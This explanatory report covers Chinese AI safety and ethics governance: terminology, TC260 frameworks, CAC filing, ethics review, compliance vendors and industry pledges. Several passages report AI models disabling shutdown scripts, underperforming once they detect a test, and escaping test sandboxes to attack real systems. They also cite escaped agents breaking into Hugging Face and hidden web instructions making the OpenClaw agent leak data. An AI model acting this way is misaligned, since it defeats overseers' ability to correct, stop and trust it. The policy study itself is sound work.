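# AI ethics and safety work inside Chinese companies and labs, and the scarcity of organisations devoted to long-term AI safety in China

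## What do "AI ethics" and "AI safety" mean in China?

China and the United States lead the world in building advanced general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. Chinese developers, like American ones, filter training data, test models before release, publish principles and sign pledges. They work under a government that tightly controls online speech and wants AI used across the economy. Two Chinese words cover most of this work: *anquan* (安全), usually translated as "safety", and *lunli* (伦理), "ethics". Neither closely matches its English counterpart, and people disagree about whether Chinese companies take AI safety seriously partly because they use the same word for different things.

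### The companies and the public bodies

Ten companies make most of the well-known Chinese models:

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous abroad in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has its roots in Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up whose models and chatbot share the name Kimi.
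- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, makes language and video models and companion apps.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao.
- Tencent, which owns WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- Baidu, the search company, makes the Ernie models and runs robotaxis.
- Huawei makes telecoms equipment, AI chips and the Pangu models.
- SenseTime started in facial recognition and now makes general-purpose models as well.

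Many of their models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the model's parameters, run them and modify them.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs the filing system, in which public chatbots must register before launch. Under CAC guidance, a national committee called TC260 drafts China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards. The industry ministry has its own think tank and testing body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry association, organises company pledges and tests. The smaller community working on severe AI risks includes Concordia AI, a Beijing-based research and convening organisation, and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their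 Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls CnAISDA's launch pivotal for China's governance of the most advanced AI.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, which in English is mostly about accidents, and security, which is mostly about enemies. Food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. Translators usually have to pick one, but Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, used both when he translated a CAICT report in his newsletter. He titled that issue *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The double translation is probably accurate, because the report's four authors came from CAICT, the AIIA, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

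In AI, *anquan* can refer to at least four concerns. Suppose a company is about to release a new chatbot to the Chinese public and put its weights online.

Content safety concerns whether a chatbot will produce text or images that are illegal, harmful or politically forbidden. This includes both instructions for self-harm and sympathetic answers about democracy in Taiwan.

A data and cyber security engineer instead asks whether the company obtained its training data lawfully, whether a user could extract someone's personal details from the model, and whether an attacker could tamper with its data or steal its weights. Chinese institutions have long experience of such work, but CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026), which Ding translated, describes AI as harder to secure than networks or databases because its sources of risk are more varied, its defences are immature, testing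 is more difficult and management routines fit it badly.

Frontier risk is the severe harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause, through misuse or through loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An evaluator would check whether a model helps an amateur to produce a pathogen or break into a power company's network. She would also check whether the model conceals its abilities or resists being switched off when it runs as an agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). Chinese official documents often mention loss of control, but *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature. "Frontier risk" is also used loosely in English.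 For example, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts biased outputs among the risks of frontier AI, alongside offensive hacking.

Long-term AI safety is work meant to prevent catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI, including systems that nobody has built yet. A researcher in this field may think the new chatbot is harmless but still worry about its successors. Testing the chatbot can't establish whether the training methods that make it follow instructions would still work on a successor far more capable than the people overseeing it, or on one that does AI research with little human involvement.

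A model can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about Taiwan may still write working malware. A company with a large, competent *anquan* department can also accurately say it works on AI *anquan*, even if the department does no work on long-term safety.

### Where ethics fits

In English-language debate, "AI ethics" tends to mean present harms such as bias and unfair treatment, while "AI safety" tends to mean catastrophe, and the two have somewhat separate communities. Chinese official documents divide the topics differently. The clearest example is the guidance on AI risks that TC260 has published every September since 2024. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) puts algorithmic bias under "algorithm safety risks", along with poor explainability. It puts ethics under "derivative" risks, which are AI's effects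 on society at large. The sentence introducing this category covers social structure, the environment, culture and ethical norms, and then the possibility of AI escaping human control.

*Lunli* therefore has more to do with social order and human relationships than "ethics" usually does in English. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), which analyses the previous year's version, mentions ethical risks from wider access to biological information and from emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. Officials also use the word for a type of rule that serves as a tool of governance. In September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun listed ethics alongside laws, policies and application norms as means to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026). The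 English phrase often suggests outside criticism of companies or the state, and that suggestion is largely missing here.

### Has the official meaning widened?

Official Chinese documents now discuss many of the catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers in Britain and America. Foreign observers disagree about how significant this is.

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, think the official idea of AI *anquan* has widened to include catastrophic risk. In 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warned in response to such arguments that talk of convergence "deserves caution". Singer had treated a pledge that major Chinese developers signed in December 2024 as a sign of consensus with Western labs on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville challenged this reading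 by looking at what the same companies had to test for under a national standard due to take effect in November 2025. The standard covers 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" first on the list, and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to the standard, so Colville considers it a fair guide to what they meant by *anquan* when they signed.

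He also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The models from Z.ai and DeepSeek named none and instead described the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some and added praise for official policy. One question put to three models is only an illustration, and the most striking sample test questions that Colville cites come from a supplement marketed alongside the standard. The standard itself is stronger evidence, and Sheehan and Singer don't really contest it. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and is likely to remain so. The remaining dispute is whether officials now also mean to act on catastrophic risk or mostly talk about it for foreign audiences.

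TC260's frameworks offer a reasonable test, since three versions now exist. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already had a passage on loss of control, though it read as a remote scenario. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power.

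Version 2.0, released in September 2025, went further. It described a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence that might come before such behaviour, and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governance principle. Among its proposed remedies, Sheehan and Singer highlight circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and the removal of sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training data. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an expert commentary on the text, considered its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

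Version 3.0, of September 2026, describes part of the scenario as having already happened. TC260 still classes loss of control as a derivative risk, but it now also lists related behaviour among the flaws of models themselves. A boxed passage describes models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test, and models that broke out of test environments and into real external systems to raise their scores. TC260 names no developer, but the last item closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository for AI models. In the preface, the drafters say that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction go beyond human control. They also call for research into shared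 norms for handling catastrophic AI risks.

TC260's definition of AI safety has widened, at least on paper, and become more specific each year. But TC260 added the new risks to the old ones and kept the political content. Version 3.0 still treats it as a safety failure when a model produces illegal information, and it classes foreign export controls on chips and software as a supply-chain risk inherent in AI. It also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". OhmyNews' *China's Chilling Warning on AI Risk* (2026), a Korean commentary on the full text, notes that threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare" appear in the same catalogue as catastrophic risks.

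It is less clear how senior officials rank these risks. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* (2026) reported that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems. But when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks that same month, he put political security first and cyberattack second. None of the six is AI escaping human control, according to the summary in HK01's *State Security Minister Lists Six AI Risks* (2026). An earlier issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, described a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but rated it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near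 term. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (2026), Sheehan judged in May that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it.

There is some evidence that the passages on catastrophic risk are not just for show abroad. TC260 released versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, though 3.0 also came out shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Sheehan and Singer add that the frameworks have led to technical standards in China. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 circulated a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

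Colville's argument is stronger on what companies must do, because the framework is only guidance. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News' *News 1+1: AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again* (2026) that it isn't mandatory law but gives regulators a benchmark for judging companies. The analyst Poe Zhao similarly says in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (2026) that TC260 asks developers to validate safety during training, while the binding rules are in other documents and apply mainly to services offered to the public. The gap between guidance and binding rules may narrow for AI agents, since China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for their safety.

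## What does Chinese law make AI companies do about safety and ethics?

China has no general AI law and seems in no hurry to pass one. Three groups of legal scholars have published drafts, but two articles in state media argued in April 2026 that conditions weren't ripe for one, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Companies instead face many narrower rules. The main ones for developers of general-purpose models are the CAC's filing system and ethics review of research, which the industry ministry oversees. Filing is well established, and a chatbot can't legally open to the public without it. The AI-specific ethics rules date only from 2026, and it's too early to know how much difference they will make.

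### Taking a chatbot through the filing process

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a company to file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The phrase is vague, but the standard case is a chatbot that anyone can use, so a start-up that has trained its own chatbot must file to open it to the public in China.

What a company has to file depends on whose model it uses. If its app simply calls a model already on the CAC's list, for example through an API (a connection that lets one program use another), it only has to register with the local cyberspace office. A start-up with its own model needs a full filing with the national CAC, and may also have to file its algorithm separately. In an April 2026 overview of Chinese AI rules, the law firm Han Kun traces the algorithm filing to regulations on recommendation algorithms (2022)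 and on "deep synthesis" (2023), which includes AI-generated text.

The start-up then writes a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, covering the sources of its training data and its security measures, according to *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, Nick Corvino's March 2026 enquiry for ChinaTalk. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords in 31 risk categories, such as political sensitivity, violence and discrimination. The list is used to filter what goes into and comes out of the model, so the service can cut off an exchange if a blocked keyword appears in a question or an answer.

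A keyword list can't catch a sensitive question phrased in innocent words, so the company also has to test the model on a bank of questions. The national standard that Colville examined sets a minimum of 2,000. Corvino cites a Wall Street Journal report that puts the number at 20,000 to 70,000. The model has to answer acceptably and refuse the questions it should refuse. The test also checks whether it refuses normal questions, so a model that refuses everything would not pass.

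The provincial cyberspace office reviews the application first, then the national CAC does. According to Corvino, this typically takes two to five months. A company whose application fails may have to start again, which could delay its launch by up to a year. Once the service is live, the company must display the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and another 955 applications had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). There were 497 new filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations are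 growing even faster, which suggests that many newcomers build on a model that somebody else has already filed. ChinaTalk's figure of more than 6,000 filings seems to include algorithms as well as services.

For roughly six months in 2023, regulators kept Chinese companies from launching ChatGPT-style models while officials wrote the standards, according to the show notes for *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast that Nathan Labenz made after two weeks in China in July 2026. Labenz also heard that companies deal with the CAC weekly and sometimes daily. This is hard to check because he withheld the names of everyone he met, but it fits with the regulator's power to decide when a product can launch.

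### A market for compliance

The CAC holds a team of five founders to the same filing requirements as Alibaba, and it doesn't clearly explain how to meet them. To find out how small teams cope, Corvino searched the shopping site Taobao for "AI evaluation testing" and messaged several sellers, posing as a start-up of Peking University students who had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen (trained it further on their own data). The first sellers broke off contact after he couldn't answer their technical questions. He then wrote a more coherent story with help from the chatbot Claude, and later conversations moved to WeChat, where he could ask about CAC filing directly.

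Vendors quoted between ¥15,000 and ¥80,000 (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for a full generative AI filing, and noticeably less for a recommendation algorithm filing. One vendor promised to write the documents in 15 working days, expected the review to take about four months, and offered a full refund if the application failed. Others offered to keep revising the documents until they passed. When Corvino asked whether he could do the filing himself, vendors usually replied that he could try, but that in some industries the documents ran to more than 500 pages.

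These asking prices give only a sense of scale, because they come from people with an interest in making the process sound hard, and Corvino never filed anything. The fee is trivial for a large company but a real expense for a student start-up, and the months of waiting may do the start-up more harm. Companies can recover some of the cost, because many cities and districts offer subsidies, computing credits or one-off rewards to those that have filed. Local governments often attach further conditions, such as local incorporation or a minimum model size.

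The Taobao vendors mostly sell paperwork. The vendor that offered a refund said it would write the materials, while the client was responsible for "optimizing the model". A company can therefore buy the documents without buying any safety work, though its model must still give acceptable answers.

A more formal group of firms sells actual testing. RealAI offers adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), content filtering and monitoring after launch. It also publishes research and offers services covering interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and loss-of-control scenarios. BotSmart helps with filing, tests for "ideological alignment", and uses its own model to grade the outputs of others. Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase have built similar services, often from their existing cybersecurity products. Some of this work goes beyond what the CAC requires.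 Z.ai, for example, has said that it uses NetEase's services to assess dangerous capabilities before deployment.

Nobody outside these firms seems to know how large the business is. Corvino asked about customer numbers and got no answer. A BotSmart white paper puts China's AI safety market at 89 billion yuan in 2024 and forecasts 242 billion by 2028, with annual growth of 22.3%. Corvino doubts the forecast, and the figures are inconsistent, since growth from 89 to 242 billion in four years would be about 28% a year. BotSmart also sells into this market. Its explanation for the demand, that companies pay because they can't launch without passing review, is more believable. If so, most of them will pay for the tests that regulators ask for, and a firm like RealAI will struggle to sell deeper ones until the rules change or a client worries about something the rules don't cover.

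### Ethics review of research

Ethics review is meant to begin before a research project starts, whereas the filing process examines a service that is ready to launch. In September 2023, ten public bodies, including the science ministry and the Central Military Commission's science and technology committee, issued trial measures for ethics review in all fields of science. The measures took effect on 1 December that year (Li, 2023, *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D*).

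The 2023 trial measures require ethics review of research that involves human participants, including their personal data, and of research on laboratory animals. They also cover other research that may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An AI project could be covered because it uses personal data or because the finished system might affect public order. Organisations in the life sciences, medicine and AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves "ethically sensitive fields". Some AI companies had already formed committees voluntarily.

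The industry ministry and its partners drafted AI-specific measures in 2025. These are now in force and are mandatory, though still labelled "trial". Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* dates their adoption to 20 March 2026, and the ministry published them in early April. They apply from the day of issue under Article 37 of the final text, which the Institute of Physics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has reprinted.

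Article 9 requires companies, universities and other organisations working on AI to set up an ethics committee. The draft included the condition "where conditions permit", which the final version drops. The duty still may not apply to all of them, because Article 9 refers to the 2023 measures, which contain a condition about sensitive fields. An organisation without a suitable committee must send its projects to an outside service centre.

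Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an English translation of all 37 articles, which set out the procedure as follows:

1. The project leader submits a research plan, an assessment of the ethical risks with plans for handling them, and a signed commitment to research ethics. The plan has to describe the algorithms, the data sources, the testing methods and the expected users.
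2. At least five committee members meet and consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. Low-risk projects can go through a simpler procedure with two reviewers.
3. Higher-risk projects then go to a group of outside experts, which the provincial or national authorities convene. This applies to systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; to systems that can sway public opinion or mobilise people; and to highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings where safety or health is at stake.
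4. The committee checks on approved projects at least once a year as a rule, or every six months for higher-risk ones, and can suspend or stop them.

Article 26 waives the expert round for projects that already fall under filing or licensing rules, provided that those rules take ethics into account. In its explanation of the measures, the industry ministry presents the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Public chatbots would otherwise seem to need the expert round, since they can sway public opinion. With the waiver, many well-known Chinese models may never go before outside ethics experts, and the CAC's check before launch could replace an expert check before development.

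It is also unclear how closely the ethics rules are tied to algorithm filing. Geopolitechs' commentary claims that companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but none of the measures' 37 articles contains such a requirement. The measures set no penalties of their own and refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Each organisation must register its ethics committee on a national platform and submit annual reports.

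The authorities are still working out the details of ethics review. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the industry ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026 in the provinces that host national AI pilot zones. CAICT and another standards institute plan to write supporting standards on risk assessment, committees and reviewers' skills, and CAICT is considering a service centre of its own. Until that work is done, a company has a lot of freedom in how seriously it reviews itself.

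As written, the controllability heading comes closest to addressing frontier risk. It covers whether a system stays robust in extreme situations, whether users can control and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. A determined committee could use these criteria to examine loss of control, but the measures don't name any dangerous capability to test for and never mention weapons.

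### Do regulators check for weapons misuse or loss of control?

Corvino claimed in March 2026 that CAC rules and enforcement rarely emphasise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, or models whose goals diverge from what people intend. He added that officials had responded little when top Chinese companies did poorly on tests of these risks.

The record up to the end of 2025 mostly supports him. The final versions of China's first national AI security standards dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI incidents, with four levels of severity and channels for reporting to regulators. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the guidelines briefly mention AI-driven cyberattacks but do not cover other dangerous misuse or loss of control. In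 October the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It commits the state to support research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, but creates no new duties for developers.

Corvino's claim is a little too broad on hacking. The incident guidelines classify a chatbot's sharing of techniques for cyberattacks or data theft as a content-safety incident, so a rule about illegal content can cover some dangerous misuse. But checking whether a chatbot refuses to explain an attack is much easier than measuring how much it could help a skilled attacker, or testing whether it could carry out the attack itself as an agent.

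Agents have been the main reason for official activity in 2026. OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that can act through a user's software, spread quickly in China early in the year. On 5 February, the industry ministry flagged security risks in some versions through its vulnerability database. In mid-March CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the agent's name. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 then drafted a practice guide covering OpenClaw from installation to removal.

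The CAC's usual tools are poorly suited to agents. Keyword lists and test questions check what a model writes, but an agent may do harm by making a payment, deleting a file or sending a command to another program. At the time of Corvino's enquiry, there was no national regime specific to agents, and they generally needed only provincial review. TC260 has since published a 90-page report that identifies 11 security threats to agents and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are practical and immediate, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Concordia AI also sees some concern about loss of control in the report's proposals to limit an agent's autonomy and let people intervene.

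TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group in March under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. At its first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". A draft cybercrime law would go further than a standard by requiring monitoring for the bulk generation of malicious code, according to Labenz's show notes. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

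Officials are now paying attention to these dangers, so Corvino's claim is out of date on that point, but it still seems right about what a developer must prove before launch. The 2026 measures on severe risks are mostly warnings, voluntary guides, drafts and plans for standards. There is no public sign that the filing process now tests whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon or hides its abilities from evaluators.

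China can write binding rules quickly when it wants to, as its new regulation on AI companions shows. The CAC released a draft for comment in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies in April 2026. The regulation took effect on 15 July. It bans virtual partners and family members for minors, and requires parental consent for users under 14. If a user talks about suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft had required a human to take over the conversation, which would have been hard to do at scale. The agencies also narrowed the rule to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, so it doesn't cover ordinary tutoring and office assistants. Like the filing rules, the regulation applies to companies with a product and users in China.

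### Why regulate services rather than models?

A group of Chinese legal and industry experts, including staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek, defended this approach in *Science* in 2025. According to Concordia AI's summary, they argued that China helps innovation by focusing its rules on companies that provide AI services and exempting research and the open release of models. Under this exemption, a lab can generally publish a model's weights without the months of review that a public chatbot needs, though research is still subject to ethics review.

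Regulating AI through companies' services also makes practical sense for the harms that Chinese rules mostly target, such as forbidden political content or a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Labenz heard that the largest models are too big for an ordinary person to run on a laptop, so most people will only ever use them through a company's service. That company can monitor conversations, block users and change its filters, and regulators know whom to contact if something goes wrong.

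These safeguards work less well against a capable attacker who has computing power and can download the model's weights. The keyword filter and the monitoring are part of the service, so they don't come with the weights. Any refusals trained into the model do come with them, but others can weaken those refusals with further training. A developer that puts most of its effort into passing the filing may therefore leave foreign users with less protection than Chinese users of its own app.

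Officials and researchers whom Labenz met seemed confident that China could contain a dangerous model after its release. The authorities could press cloud companies to stop hosting it and have it delisted, and Labenz thinks they could plausibly find an unregistered operator from its electricity use. No other government has as much control, so a release that China could partly undo at home would be permanent everywhere else. Labenz thinks the people he met overlook this, especially for biological risks that could eventually come back to China.

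Some Chinese scholars want to close the gap in oversight of open models. The *Science* paper suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks from misuse of open ones. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University think open models don't urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that. They say China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track where they spread. They propose a permanent assessment centre and three tiers of control based on how capable and widely available a model is. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may adopt some form of tiering.

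The government has strong reasons to go slowly in restricting open models. They win Chinese companies attention, talent and goodwill abroad, and put pressure on expensive American rivals, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. The limits the government has considered also serve purposes other than safety. In July 2026 officials discussed export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). They also discussed making the theft or leak of Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law, which suggests that keeping valuable technology at home was part of the aim. By the end of October there were new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI interpreted as "not the end of open weight".

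## What have company ethics committees and voluntary pledges achieved?

Chinese AI companies wrote ethics principles years before the law required ethics review, and since 2024 most big model developers have signed safety pledges. The results are modest and hard to see from outside. Companies publish little about what their ethics committees decide, and the three Chinese companies that promised to publish a safety framework don't seem to have done so. The pledges may matter more as early drafts of government rules than as self-imposed limits.

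### Principles first, then committees

Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, presented four principles for AI at a big-data fair in Guiyang in May 2018. The highest was that AI must be safe and controllable. He also wanted more equal access to the technology, AI that helps people learn and grow instead of replacing them, and AI that brings people more freedom and opportunity. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, suggested the same year that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. That October, Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an American-led body in which companies and civil society groups discuss good practice, but Baidu left in 2020.

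The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019 with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The 15 principles are grouped under research, use and governance. Most deal with familiar topics such as privacy, fairness and informed consent. But one encourages continuing research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) and of superintelligence, and another calls for cooperation to avoid a malicious AI race. Long-term risk was therefore part of Chinese AI ethics well before ChatGPT, although the principles left each organisation to decide what to do about it.

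Megvii, a facial recognition company, published guidelines in July 2019 on legitimacy, human oversight, reliability, fairness, accountability and privacy, and formed an ethics committee. SenseTime, its main rival, followed in January 2020. Alibaba created a committee on the ethics of science and technology in September 2022, and its payments affiliate, Ant Group, had one by early 2023.

The later committees weren't entirely voluntary. In March 2022 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, called for the kind of ethics committee that the 2023 trial measures would require.

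SenseTime's committee includes outside experts as well as company staff, and the company says it reviews products for ethical risk. Alibaba brought in outside academics as advisers. This is probably better than a panel made up only of executives, but it's difficult to tell how much the outsiders can change. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) described companies' internal ethics and governance practices as "largely a black box". Companies rarely publish how many projects a committee has rejected or changed, or whether management can overrule it, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge these committees.

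Their staffing claims are also hard to use as evidence. In December 2023 Ni Xingjun, a senior vice president at Ant, said that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics. That would be a high share at any company. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the start-up 01.AI, and two other prominent figures in Chinese AI had suggested that minimum shares of staff or funding for AI safety be set at 10% to 20%. Concordia AI couldn't verify Ni's claim, though it saw partial support in an international standard on testing the security of language models, whose lead authors all came from Ant. The standard is decent evidence that Ant has capable security testers, but weak evidence for the 20% figure, since "ethics" might cover anything from research on bias to routine content filtering.

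### Ethics at the facial recognition companies

Megvii and SenseTime had a particular reason to talk about ethics, because they sold facial recognition to the Chinese police. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put both companies on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed organisations. It also added six other technology companies, including the speech recognition firm iFlytek, and 20 Chinese government bodies. The department said all 28 were implicated in human rights abuses in a campaign of mass detention and high-tech surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

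Both companies rejected the charge. Megvii said there were no grounds for the listing, that projects in Xinjiang had brought in about 1% of its revenue in 2018, and that it had earned nothing there in the first half of 2019. SenseTime said it obeyed the law wherever it operated, and pointed to the AI code of ethics it was developing. Its ethics committee started work three months later.

In December 2021 the US Treasury went further and barred Americans from investing in SenseTime. According to the Treasury, the company had developed facial recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs, and its patent applications had highlighted the ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks. SenseTime said the accusations were unfounded and reflected a fundamental misperception of the company. It postponed its Hong Kong share sale,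 then completed it before the end of the month.

The most specific evidence about Megvii comes from an internal Huawei document that became public in December 2020. It described a 2018 test of a camera system that used Megvii's software and could alert the police when it recognised a Uyghur. Huawei said this had only been a test, and Megvii said it didn't design its systems to target or label ethnic groups. The test took place a year before Megvii published its guidelines, so it can't show that the company broke them. But an ethics committee at such a company would need to be able to stop products like this.

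The sanctions are administrative decisions by a government that was in a wider dispute with China, and no court has tested them. An ethics committee with some independence could have helped outsiders judge the case by publishing, for example, a review of the company's contracts in Xinjiang or a rule about which police uses the company would refuse. Neither company is known to have done this. When Megvii, SenseTime and iFlytek signed the AIIA's safety commitments five years later, they promised to protect user data and to study bias in new applications of AI. The commitments contain nothing about customers or uses a company should refuse.

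### Who signed the safety pledges

The safety pledges began abroad in May 2024, when 16 organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, and Z.ai was the only Chinese signatory. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three.

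By then China had its own pledge, the AIIA's AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies endorsed on 24 December 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called it the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. The China AI Industry Alliance's (2024) list of signatories includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, SenseTime and ByteDance's cloud business, along with all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, but Moonshot is the most obvious omission.

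A revised version came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, this time under the name of CnAISDA. The first five commitments stayed the same, and a new seventh promised international cooperation. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) says that the revision puts slightly more emphasis on frontier safety, because the sixth commitment now mentions the misuse of AI in high-risk scenarios. But the sixth commitment no longer promises to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, so the revision is stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control.

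DeepSeek signed the commitments in 2024, but it is unclear whether it dropped out in 2025. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes DeepSeek and some other important companies as "conspicuously absent" from the second round. If DeepSeek did drop out, that would be a worrying sign, since it was China's best-known lab. However, it isn't clear that there was a second round of company signatures. The announcement of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) presents the text as an initiative of the network's members, which are universities, labs and think tanks, and it names no company signatories. Concordia AI reports that five companies joined the original 17 signatories, which included DeepSeek. An unsigned reader comment below Elmgren, Singer and Guest's article also disputes their account, claiming that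 DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they carried out the first commitments. DeepSeek's absence in 2025 may only mean that nobody asked the original signatories to sign again.

The five new signatories were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. They widened the range of companies behind the pledge but did not include another leading model developer.

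### How the Seoul and AIIA texts differ

The two pledges cover many of the same topics, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. They differ most on what a company should do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

| Topic | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external testing for "severe and novel threats" | Expert testing before each release or update, focused on general abilities and on fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
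| Transparency | A published safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and public information on how the company applies it | Disclosure of safety measures and of a model's abilities, limits and risks |
| Internal structures | Roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | A named leader, a specialised team and a clear process for identifying and reducing risks |
| Thresholds | Levels of intolerable risk, and no development or deployment if safeguards can't keep a model below them | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |

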